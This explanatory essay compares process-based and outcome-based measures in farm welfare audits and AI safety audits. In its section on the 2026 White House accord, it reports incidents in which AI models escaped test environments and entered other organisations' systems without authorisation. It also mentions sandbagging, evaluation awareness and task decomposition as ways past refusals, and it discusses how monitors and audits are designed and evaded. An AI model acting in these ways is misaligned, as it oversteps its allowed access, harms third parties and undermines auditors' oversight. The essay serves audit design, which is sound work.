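# Outcome-based and process-based measures in AI safety audits: lessons from farm animal welfare auditing

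## Farm audits, AI safety audits and the two kinds of measure

In an audit, someone, usually an outsider, examines an organisation against a written standard so that other people can rely on the verdict. Process measures record what the organisation has in place, such as policies, equipment, trained staff and records, and what it does. Outcome measures record the results, such as the state of the animals on a farm or the behaviour of a product.

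Farm animal welfare inspectors have used both outcome-based and process-based measures for decades, and scientists have studied how well each performs. Outside audits of AI safety are much newer. Their designers have to decide, with little evidence of their own, how much to check a company's safety procedures and how much to check how its AI models behave and what harm they do. The farm evidence is relevant to that decision to the extent that the two kinds of audit are alike.

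### How a farm assurance scheme works

An assurance scheme is a private programme that inspects farms against a written standard and certifies those that comply. Livestock producers, mainly in Scotland, started the first British schemes to show the quality of their meat in an increasingly competitive market, according to the Farm Animal Welfare Council's *Report on the Welfare Implications of Farm Assurance Schemes* (2005). The council, which advised the British government, said shoppers want such schemes because they care about qualities they cannot see in the product, and the supply chain is too long for them to ask the farmer.

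The largest British scheme is Red Tractor. It had about 61,000 member farm enterprises, according to an older memorandum from the Food Standards Agency, the UK's food regulator. Red Tractor writes the standards but does not inspect anyone. Independent companies called certification bodies employ the assessors and issue the certificates, and a national accreditation service checks that these companies are competent and impartial.

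The standard is a long list of requirements, with notes on how the assessor will judge each one. Under Red Tractor's *Dairy Standards* (2025), a farmer must have a written plan for fires, power cuts, extreme weather and failures of feed or water equipment, and a training record for every worker. The 2022 edition requires a written health plan that a vet signs and reviews every year, and at least one cubicle (a stall to lie in) for every cow.

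During the visit, the assessor walks round the farm with the farmer, looks at the animals, reads the paperwork and talks to the staff. Farms usually get up to 28 days' notice, according to Red Tractor's *About assessments*. Dairy farms normally have a routine visit at least every 18 months, and the same assessor may not make more than three in a row to one farm. For each requirement, the assessor records whether the farm complies and may add a comment. Lin, Mullan and Main (2018), in *Use of welfare outcome information*, analysed 449 reports of Red Tractor dairy visits from 2010 and 2011, each with 166 questions of this form. The assessor points out breaches but may not advise on how to correct them.

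A farmer who fails an item normally has 28 days to send the certification body proof of correction, such as a photograph, an invoice or a letter from the vet. The certification body may suspend the certificate at once for a major breach of a "key" requirement, according to Red Tractor's *Sanctions*. After three months of suspension, the farm loses its certificate and has to apply again. Poor results on a pig, poultry or dairy farm also trigger an unannounced spot check. Red Tractor gives animal welfare items more weight than documentation when deciding which farms need one, according to its *Risk-based approach to assessments*.

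The sanctions have force because a farm without a certificate has trouble selling its milk. Lin and colleagues note that the major British retailers require their dairy suppliers to be certified, which makes certification more or less compulsory for farmers. Buyers also benefit because they don't need to run their own audits, according to *Purpose, scope and value of farm assurance* (2026), by the National Farmers' Union and the farming levy board AHDB. Public inspectors rely on the certificate too, checking hygiene on assured dairy farms every ten years and on other dairy farms every six months to two years.

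### What an AI safety audit is

In an AI safety audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a developer's safety claims, systems and practices against a standard. This definition follows *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes such audits for frontier AI developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest current level of capability.

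In their account the auditor does two jobs. One is to verify specific claims, for example a company's figure for the computing power that went into training a model. The other is to evaluate the company's systems and practices against its own safety policies, the applicable regulations and the best practice of the industry. (AI researchers more often use "evaluation" for something narrower, a test of how a model or safeguard behaves under set conditions.)

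Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company. The risks they list are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour of the AI system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The scope also includes models the company uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. One audit might therefore involve testing a model, reading governance records and interviewing staff.

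They also grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out deception by the company on anything material. In January 2026, they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and considered the top two not yet feasible. They said that standards for outside assessment of AI were still at an early stage, whereas a farm assessor works from a settled list of questions.

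### What the two have in common

Farm auditors and AI safety auditors both judge conditions that outsiders cannot easily observe. A shopper cannot tell from a bottle of milk whether the cow was lame, and a hospital that buys access to an AI model cannot tell from ordinary use how often the model's safeguards fail under attack. Much of the information that would help the hospital is confidential, some of it for good reason.

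The business under audit also has an interest in the result. A farmer who fails may lose the farm's main buyers. Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers pursue capability, speed and market position while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release, and that their safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early. Red Tractor says its use of independent assessors means nobody is "marking their own homework", and Brundage and colleagues similarly warn against companies "grading their own homework". They name food supply chains among the systems that already receive stricter outside scrutiny than AI.

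The comparison between farm audits and AI safety audits has limits. Thousands of dairy farms keep similar animals in similar buildings, so a scheme can compare one with another, but only a few companies build frontier AI. Farm schemes treat a finding as good for a year or more, while a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because the developer keeps changing the model and the software around it. The most important difference for choosing measures is that a farm auditor can examine the animals whose welfare is at stake. An AI model's behaviour matters to a safety auditor mainly because of its effects on people elsewhere, whom the auditor never visits.

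### Exact definitions and the chain from policy to harm

In an audit, a process measure records what an organisation has or does, such as a policy, team, record, piece of equipment or control. An outcome measure records the resulting condition or behaviour, such as the share of lame cows in a herd or the rate at which a safeguard fails.

Welfare scientists divide these measures into three types. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which gives the EU scientific advice, set out the usual terms in its *Statement on the use of animal-based measures* (2012). Resource-based measures describe the animal's surroundings, such as space, housing and bedding. Management-based measures describe what the farmer does, such as how often they milk the cows or whether they give pain relief before a painful procedure. Both are process measures. Animal-based measures are outcome measures, because they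 record how the animal responds to these inputs or what effect the inputs have on it. An assessor can take them directly, by watching or examining the animal, or indirectly, from records of health, growth or culling (the removal of animals from the herd).

British schemes often use the term "inputs" for both resources and management. The RSPCA (2026), an animal charity that publishes its own dairy cattle standards, describes farm welfare standards as "primarily based on 'inputs'" and adds a separate assessment of outcomes at each scheme visit.

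The definitions place every measure on a chain of cause and effect. On a farm the chain begins with housing and feed, passes through stockmanship (the skill and care of the people who handle the animals) and ends in the condition of the animal. EFSA points out that the links are usually complex, because one factor can alter the effect of another and the same surroundings can affect animals differently according to age or stage of lactation. A few links are strong. Access to water predicts thirst so well that an assessor can inspect the water supply instead of the cow. *Developing effective welfare measures for cattle* (Knierim, Winckler and colleagues, 2021) favours checking the number of water points, their flow and their cleanliness, because pinching the skin to test for dehydration is unreliable and blood sampling is invasive and slow.

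For an AI developer, the chain has five links: a written policy, the practice that staff follow, the behaviour of the model or safeguard in tests, its behaviour in use, and harm. The policy may be part of a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

| Field | Link in the chain | Example of an audit item | Kind of measure |
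|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | Housing and feed | At least one cubicle for each cow | Process |
| Farm | Stockmanship | Staff treat lame cows as the health plan lays down | Process |
| Farm | Condition of the animal | Share of cows that walk lame | Outcome |
| AI | Written policy | A rule against releasing a model before safeguard tests | Process |
| AI | Practice followed | Evidence that staff ran the tests before release | Process |
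| AI | Behaviour in tests | Share of harmful requests that got past the safeguard | Outcome |
| AI | Behaviour in use | Share of real conversations in which the safeguard failed | Outcome |
| AI | Harm | Number of attacks that people carried out with the model's help | Outcome |

Farm audits also separate policy from practice. One requirement in Red Tractor's 2025 edition aims to end the routine killing of calves. The assessor checks that the farmer has a written breeding and management policy, and separately looks for evidence that the farmer follows it. Both are process measures, and a farm can pass the first and fail the second. The number of calves that die in their first six weeks, which farmers are to collate each year under the 2022 edition, is an outcome measure.

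"Outcome" in AI can thus mean any of the last three links, and two people who both call for outcome-based audits may want different things. Suppose a safeguard should stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. An auditor sends the model a thousand harmful requests, and it helps with ten. Once the model is on sale, attackers try methods the auditor did not think of, and a larger share of their requests succeeds. There may still be no harm, because the targets had good defences, or the harm may be severe, because a single success was enough. Inferring one of these outcomes from another requires further argument. A model may also show signs of recognising the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and its behaviour there may then differ from its behaviour in use.

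Farm assessors face a milder form of this gap. An assessor who watches cows walk to the milking parlour sees them in their usual surroundings, doing something they do every day. The day may be untypical, but the assessor does not have to set up an artificial situation to observe them.

### Hard cases

Professional assessors disagree about how to classify some items. Lin and colleagues asked 35 assessors from the Red Tractor dairy scheme to sort eleven common report comments into outcome-based and resource-based. Thirty-two called "good welfare noted" outcome-based, although the researchers had considered that comment too vague for either label. Most assessors (28) classified "comprehensive and up to date health plan" as resource-based, but they were inconsistent on several of the other comments.

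An auditor can classify an item as outcome-based or process-based by what it records, regardless of the kind of document it comes from. How the figure was produced affects how far the auditor should trust it, but not how it is classified.

A mortality figure that an assessor copies from the farm's own records is an outcome measure, even though no assessor saw an animal die. EFSA counts records of health and culling as indirect animal-based measures, and *A Prototype Tool to Enable Farmers to Measure and Improve the Welfare* (Colditz, Ferguson and colleagues, 2014) places mortality in the group of measures that concern the animal. The same records can also supply a process measure, if the assessor only checks that the farmer keeps them.

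The figure does partly reflect the farmer's decisions. Knierim and colleagues warn that farmers decide when to cull a cow based on milk and meat prices, subsidies and breeding plans as well as its health, and that farm records are often incomplete. Treatment records are even harder to interpret, because a farm that rarely gives antibiotics may have healthy cows, or it may leave sick ones untreated or send them to slaughter. EFSA lists documents on antibiotic use among the measures that are not animal-based, which fits the rule because they record what the farmer did.

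The same question arises when a company document reports the results of a red team, a group that deliberately attacks a model to find its weaknesses. An auditor who notes that the company ran a red-team exercise is recording a process measure, while one who notes that four in a hundred attacks succeeded is recording an outcome measure at the test link, though an indirect one. The auditor can strengthen this outcome measure by checking the figure against the original logs, and strengthen it further by repeating the attacks. Without access to the logs or the model, a quoted figure may be worth little because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, outsiders can rarely tell from public information what the precise test conditions were or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

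Incident logs contain both kinds of measure. Whether the company keeps a log and how staff respond to each incident are process measures. The number and severity of incidents are outcome measures, at the link of use or of harm depending on what the entries describe. The count also depends on how hard the company looks for incidents. A short log can mean few incidents or poor detection, and to tell which, an auditor has to examine the company's process for finding incidents.

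A board meeting that took place is a process measure because it is something the organisation did. People can mistake it for an outcome measure because it is a real event, not just a written promise to meet, and in everyday speech it is an "outcome" of the company's governance policy. Minutes showing that the board debated a risk report for three hours, or even delayed a release, are also process measures. The board could have done all of this whether the model's safeguards were strong or weak, so these items belong with practice followed.

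The rule is hard to apply to some items because their wording combines the two kinds of measure. Several requirements in Red Tractor's 2022 edition call for "no unmanaged welfare outcomes", for example in hair loss, lesions and swellings. Under the guidance, the farmer should be aware of these conditions, know how common they are in the herd and actively manage any problem. A herd with many swollen legs can therefore pass if the farmer knows about them and is acting on them, which makes the item a process measure about an outcome. An AI audit would have an equivalent item if it checked whether a developer tracks and responds to successful attacks on its safeguards, without limiting how many succeed.

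### The argument for auditing outcomes

People pressed for outcome measures on farms because they were dissatisfied with inspections that looked mostly at inputs. The abstract of *Animal welfare assessment in farm assurance schemes* describes assessments as based almost entirely on resources and management, with little attention to the resulting state of welfare. The Farm Animal Welfare Council recognised that schemes had taken this approach because inputs are clear-cut and an assessor can check them fairly quickly with a tick-box form. In many cases, it added, the assessor could finish without looking at the animals. It recommended that schemes include more and more welfare outcomes.

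The move to outcome measures has been slow and partial. Lin and colleagues reported that Red Tractor dairy assessors had begun to score ten cows in each herd for lameness, lesions, swellings, dirtiness and body condition. Yet Red Tractor's *Dairy Scheme*, which sets out the priorities of a 2026 review, still lists "incorporating outcome measures" among its longer-term aims.

The argument behind the demand has five premises. Worded so as to cover AI developers as well as farms, it runs as follows.

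1. Good procedures do not guarantee good outcomes.
2. Outcome indicators track what matters.
3. Different auditors would record the same outcome.
4. Auditing an outcome does not spoil it as a measure.
5. An audit can observe enough to reach a verdict.

Therefore, audits should measure outcomes.

Premise 1, the objection to process measures, is that following good procedures doesn't guarantee good outcomes. A farmer can provide every cubicle that the standard demands and still have lame cows, and a developer can fully follow its safety framework and still release a model whose safeguards fail. How much the premise matters depends on how often this happens. If good procedures nearly always brought good outcomes, an auditor could save effort by checking procedures alone, just as an auditor can check that animals have water instead of assessing whether they are thirsty.

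Premise 2 concerns validity, the degree to which an indicator measures what it is meant to measure. The Farm Animal Welfare Council held that animal-based measures are in principle more relevant because they concern the animals directly. But even a direct measure may not be fully valid. Counting lame cows captures one source of pain but leaves out fear. Similarly, a model's rate of refusing harmful requests in a test matters only if it relates to what attackers can achieve in practice.

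Premise 3 concerns the person who records the indicator. Two assessors counting cubicles should reach the same number, but they may disagree about whether a cow is limping. In *Implementing Welfare Quality® in UK assurance schemes*, Heath, Lin and colleagues (2014) report the criticism that outcome measures involve subjective interpretation and leave room for assessor bias, and they regard standard scoring and training as vital for that reason. In an AI audit, graders may disagree about whether a model's answer would have helped an attacker, and teams of testers may differ in how hard they try to break a safeguard.

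Premise 4 is about incentives. Once a certificate depends on a number, the business has a reason to improve that number by any available means. A farmer who expects the assessor to count lame cows may treat them earlier or send them to slaughter the week before the visit. A developer may build a better safeguard or train its model on questions like those in the test. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to protect their criteria against such gaming.

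Premise 5 concerns quantity. A farm assessor sees only some of the cows for part of one day, and the RSPCA cautions that its own outcome assessment will not always give a definitive figure for how common a problem is on the farm. In AI audits, the amount of evidence available may differ from link to link. An auditor can generate as much test behaviour as time and money allow, but has to wait for harm to occur, and the most serious harms may never have happened before.

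The conclusion may also mean either that outcome measures should replace process measures or that auditors should use both. Replacement would need much stronger premises. EFSA's *Dairy cows and pigs* judges animal responses the most effective way to evaluate welfare, but favours keeping other measures where they clearly prevent a problem, such as checking a cowshed for sharp objects that stick out. An assessor who finds one does not need to wait for it to injure a cow.

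## What AI safety audits check in 2026

By late 2026, several sets of written rules covered the safety work of AI developers. They included a voluntary accord with the White House, a European code, two American state laws and an international management standard. Nearly all the items in these rules are process measures, but outside assessors have mostly tested models, which produces outcome measures.

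### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The document sets out four "layers" of controls and audits. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes it at length, each company must have:

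- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and oversees the repairs.

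The controls should also ensure that models do not hack into technical systems or access them in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that this wording followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

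The accord itself gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies (with SpaceX, xAI's parent, now listed in its place) agreed dates for five steps with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

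All five commitments are process measures. The deadlines may be useful, since an auditor cannot assess controls that do not exist, but a company could meet all of them with controls that work badly.

The pledges are also voluntary. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, a developer that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty, whereas a dairy farm that loses its Red Tractor certificate has trouble selling its milk.

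### What the accord's auditors would examine

The external auditor has to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and could use process measures or outcome measures to do so. Suppose a company runs a monitor, a program that checks for signs that a model is trying to break into outside systems. The auditor could use process measures, confirming that the monitor was switched on, that it covered every model and that staff followed up its alerts. Alternatively, the auditor could measure outcomes in a test by staging a hundred break-in attempts and counting how many the monitor catches.

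The accord's wording allows an auditor to stage attempts or examine the records. Staged attempts would show how much gets past the monitor, at least for the kinds of attempt the auditor thought of. The records might reveal a problem that no staged attempt would find, such as an internal model that the company never connected to the monitor. Brundage and colleagues want staged attacks to be a core part of audits of misuse and security. They point to penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack an organisation's computer systems to find unexpected weaknesses, instead of only checking whether the organisation meets its documented requirements.

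The phrase "as intended" also does not specify how good the controls have to be. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". If each company writes its own standards, a company that intends its monitor to catch 60% of break-in attempts could pass by catching 60%, while a company with a target above 90% could fail by catching 90%. Red Tractor avoids this problem by writing one standard for every dairy farm. The signatories of the accord have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, so the differences between companies may shrink.

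Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then reports favourably on those controls. Her remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and independent review of their work.

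Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from rules that favoured accredited assessors. But the gap she describes is real, and it matters more because the companies hire their own auditors.

### The European code, state laws and ISO/IEC 42001

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter has ten commitments. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to write a safety framework, identify the most serious risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. The developer must also put safety measures and security measures in place, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, assign responsibility for risk within the company, report serious incidents and keep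 further documentation.

All ten commitments are process measures under the definitions used here, because each is something the developer does. Some still require outcome evidence. The developer normally has to test the model to analyse a risk, and it must include the results in its report to the AI Office. It decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing those results with risk levels it has defined itself. This commitment is similar to Red Tractor's "no unmanaged welfare outcomes", which a farmer can meet by knowing about a problem and managing it. The AI Office can check that the developer measured the risk and applied its own rule, but the code sets no common limit on, for example, how often a safeguard may fail.

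Under the code, developers should also have independent outside evaluators test their models unless, for example, they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Some people read parts of the Act and the code as implying a need for independent auditors, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Testing a model is only part of an auditor's job, however, because the test does not show whether the company follows its safety framework.

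California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on publication. It gives large developers five main duties:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model
- send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days
- give staff a way to raise concerns anonymously.

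A developer can use documents and dates to show that it has met most of these duties. It is harder for outsiders to establish whether the developer follows its own framework, because the evidence is in internal records of tests and release decisions. The law does not require an outside audit, but the developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Neither law limits how many incidents a developer may have, so the duty to report them is a process measure.

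The laws and the code also differ in the risks they cover. Brundage and colleagues compared them against their own four risk categories and found that the European code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour of the AI system and information security, and partly covers social effects. The two state laws fully cover only information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social effects. An auditor who checked a developer only against the state laws would therefore have no reason to ask whether its chatbot encourages self-harm.

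ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is closest in form to a farm assurance scheme. An organisation that wants a certificate hires an outside certification body to inspect it against a list of requirements. The standard applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI and covers its management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines for managing AI. The inspector would look for an AI policy, named people in charge, risk and impact assessments, records of testing and monitoring, internal audits and reviews by senior management. An annex adds 38 similar controls.

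The standard sets no maximum failure rate for a model. A developer could use poor test results as evidence of compliance, as long as it followed its own procedures for handling them. Organisations as different as a hospital and a frontier AI developer can therefore use the standard, but a buyer can learn little from the certificate about how a particular model behaves.

Commercial certifiers have begun to combine the two kinds of measure. Desai describes a joint offering from AICPA, a professional body for accountants, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI systems. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of an organisation's controls over data and security, with technical tests of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter.

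### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues say more than any of these rules about what evidence an auditor should have. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), summarised in the following table, differ in how long the audit lasts, what the company lets the auditor see and what kinds of error or deception the auditor could still miss. They estimate the costs "with very high uncertainty".

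| Level | Length and cost | Access to models | Access to the company | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Written statements, organisation chart, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some view of the models' internals; samples of training and test logs; all safeguards removable | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
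| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data | Any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, model weights and checks on the hardware | Several audit teams with full access; inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

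At AAL-1, the auditor collects outcome evidence first-hand by testing the model, but takes most of the process evidence on trust from the company's account of its own procedures. In a sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, auditors "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This conclusion applies to one system, tested for three weeks with particular methods. A more skilled tester might have drawn out abilities that the auditors missed.

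At AAL-2, the auditor collects first-hand evidence about both outcomes and processes. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations, attacks the model more thoroughly and looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test. The auditor also reads release checklists and records of concerns that staff raised with managers, and interviews people in several departments to learn how the company makes decisions in practice. In the sample conclusion for this level, the auditors report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure.

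Internal records can show failures that a model test would not. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models for months before a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An auditor who only tested the model might have found the dangerous ability, but would have needed emails or interviews to learn that staff had already raised the problem.

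Much of the extra work at the top two levels is checking whether the company is hiding anything. Auditors would track its use of computing power to detect undisclosed training runs, and at AAL-4 they would take apart samples of its hardware to look for tampering. These are process measures, since they record what the company did. They support the outcome measures by showing that the auditors tested the models that mattered.

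Brundage and colleagues explain why this is necessary by describing four ways in which a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole:

- **The company has other models.** The auditor tests the best-known product, while a riskier model with broader permissions runs inside the company.
- **The settings change.** The company gives the same model a new tool or relaxes a filter, and the old test result no longer applies.
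- **Safe parts combine into an unsafe system.** A model refuses harmful requests in a chat but carries out the same task when other software breaks it into many small steps.
- **The auditor examines the wrong boundary.** The public service is well protected, but thieves can copy the model from a poorly guarded internal server and run it without safeguards.

In each case, the auditor may have measured the outcome accurately. To know how widely the result applies, the auditor also needs process evidence, such as a full list of the company's models, a record of changes to their settings and an account of who can access the servers.

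They also propose checking different items at different intervals. An auditor would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, because they change slowly. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated systems would continuously monitor the behaviour of a model in use, because it can change from day to day. Much of the outcome evidence would arrive far more often than the governance evidence, whereas a farm assessor collects both on the same visit.

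The levels are a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that test or certify AI and could gain from more auditing. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, given investment in standard methods and in protecting companies' secrets. The White House accord does not specify a level of assurance, so an audit at AAL-1 would probably satisfy it, even though the auditor could not detect deliberate concealment.

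### What outside assessors have done so far

Brundage and colleagues also surveyed the outside assessments done by December 2025. They wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist, but they placed a few very recent reviews at AAL-1, its lowest level. Most assessors had tested what models can do, such as writing working attack code. A growing number had also tested what models tend to do, such as whether they deceive users. Assessors had paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk, to their safety culture or to the controls that surround a model.

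Existing work has concentrated on outcomes, specifically behaviour in tests. A likely reason is that most assessors had no more access than ordinary users. Anyone with an account can send questions to a model on public sale, but only the company can open its decision records. Farm assessors, by contrast, found inputs easier to check than animals.

Government institutes have had some of the best access. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release, and in some collaborations government testers have also seen internal documents and a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two institutes found safety problems that the developers fixed before release. This is good evidence that outside tests can improve a product, but it does not show how many problems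 the testers missed, and developers chose whether to take part.

A few assessors have examined a company's safety argument as well as its model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at AAL-1. Outside reviewers also examined the safety work behind gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. Such reviews can expose weak reasoning or missing tests, but at AAL-1 the reviewer depends heavily on what the company supplies, much as a farm assessor relies on the farmer's records for mortality figures.

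OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's models. Both had the expertise to do this well, but they are direct competitors, so neither is neutral.

Outside checks of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks appear to have been much rarer than model tests. These checks are the nearest equivalent to a routine farm inspection. Model tests usually assessed a system at a single point in time, and companies often updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. The documents that companies publish with a new model sometimes left out the test methods or the name of the outside evaluator. Companies and evaluators usually did not publish a detailed threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. Without one, a reader cannot easily tell whether a good test result means that harm is less likely.

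Companies and evaluators usually set the terms in confidential contracts, and the company could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published initial best practices for outside assessments, and Brundage and colleagues welcome these as an early step.

### A count of the items

The table below uses the earlier definitions of process and outcome measures to classify each item by what an auditor would have to record to mark it as met. A duty to test or monitor a model's behaviour is therefore a process measure. An item falls under "both" if the auditor has to record a process and an outcome together. The rows for the accord, the code and ISO/IEC 42001 count items as the documents divide them. The California row counts the five main duties listed earlier, and New York's similar law has no separate row. The Assurance Levels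 row counts the methods that Brundage and colleagues list for AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two levels they recommend for use now.

Two of the classifications are open to dispute. The accord's internal controls are meant to ensure that models do not hack other systems, which could be read as a requirement about behaviour. The European commitment is to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and that decision depends on test results. These items count as process measures here because the company, not the auditor, sets the limit and takes the measurement. Moving them to "both" would still leave the accord and the code without a purely outcome-based item.

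The count in each row depends on how finely a document divides its requirements, so the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 are not necessarily more demanding than the accord's four layers. Lin and colleagues made a similar tally for farms from the comments in Red Tractor's dairy reports.

| Instrument | Items counted | Process | Outcome | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | 4 layers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
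| Commitments of 3 December 2026 | 5 dated commitments | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | 10 commitments | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| California's SB 53 | 5 main duties | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 38 annex controls | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| AAL-1 (proposed) | 4 audit methods | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| AAL-2 (proposed) | 6 audit methods | 3 | 2 | 1 |

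## Certified compliance and measured outcomes

Most of the items in that count are process measures, so a developer could meet nearly all of them and still have models that behave badly. Premise 1, that good procedures do not guarantee good outcomes, matters most if such failures are common. There is little evidence on how common they are among AI developers, but researchers have compared farms' certificates and inspection results with the condition of their animals.

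A certificate shows only that an assessor found the required items on the day of the visit, so it is weaker evidence than good procedures. Studies of certified farms therefore test the combined effect of the standard, the assessor and the farmer's conduct between visits.

### Dairy farms with and without a certificate

In the winter of 2000 to 2001, researchers visited 28 English dairy farms in Freedom Food, the RSPCA's certification scheme, and 25 farms outside it. They examined the farms' records, asked the farmers how common various diseases were, and observed the cows. *Effect of the RSPCA Freedom Food scheme on the welfare of dairy cattle* (Main, Whay and colleagues, 2003) reports that the certified farms did better on 12 indicators, including mastitis (an infection of the udder), cleanliness and body condition. The certified farms did worse on eight, including lameness, injuries to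 the hock (a joint in the hind leg) and difficulty in standing up.

Counting 12 against 8 treats every indicator as equally important, but experts do not seem to weigh them equally. In a second study, *Preliminary investigation into the use of expert opinion* (2003), the same team showed vets and animal behaviour specialists 25 pairs of farms, with ten results for each farm, and asked which farm in each pair had better welfare. The experts' answers followed the differences in lameness and difficulty rising, but had no significant relationship with the other eight results, which included mastitis, thin cows and dirty udders. The Freedom Food farms had done worse on the two measures that mattered most to the experts.

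The researchers also asked a panel of 50 experts how bad each problem had to be before a farmer should intervene. The share of farms past that point differed significantly between the two groups only for dull coats, which were less common on certified farms. With 53 farms, the study could have missed moderate differences on other measures, so it does not prove that the groups were equally good.

Serious problems were common on certified farms. *Assessment of the welfare of dairy cattle using animal-based measurements* (Whay, Main and colleagues, 2003) reported the panel's verdict on the same 53 farms, with certified and uncertified farms combined. More than three-quarters of the experts thought that 32 farms needed to reduce mastitis and at least 42 needed to reduce lameness. As many needed to act on overgrown claws, on swollen and ulcerated hocks and on injuries from the animals' surroundings.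 Only 25 of the farms were uncertified, so at least 17 of the 28 certified farms were among those judged to need action on lameness.

These visits are 25 years old, but later figures for lameness are similar. *National farm assurance scheme demonstrates welfare outcome improvements* (Mullan, Wiltshire and colleagues) cites a review in which the average share of lame cows in British research studies ranged from 18% to 37%, and a more recent study that found 32%. By the time of that recent study, Red Tractor farms produced more than 95% of British milk, so most of the lame cows that researchers counted must have lived on certified farms.

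### Where certified farms did better

Other comparisons favour certification, particularly where the label requires a different way of keeping the animals. Bartlett, Balmford and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing the quantitative characterization of farm animal welfare*, studied 74 British pig-rearing systems, which together held about 5% of the country's pigs. They scored each system with the Welfare Quality protocol, a European farm assessment built mainly on animal-based measures. Organic and woodland systems scored significantly higher than Red Tractor systems and those with no label. Free-range systems also scored higher than Red Tractor ones.

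The study found no significant difference between Red Tractor and unlabelled systems, although only four of the 74 systems had no label. Red Tractor's pig standard builds on the legal minimum and allows fully slatted floors and farrowing crates, which confine a sow around the time she gives birth. Organic rules require outdoor access and strictly limit mutilations. A process requirement can therefore be associated with better outcomes when it changes how the animals live.

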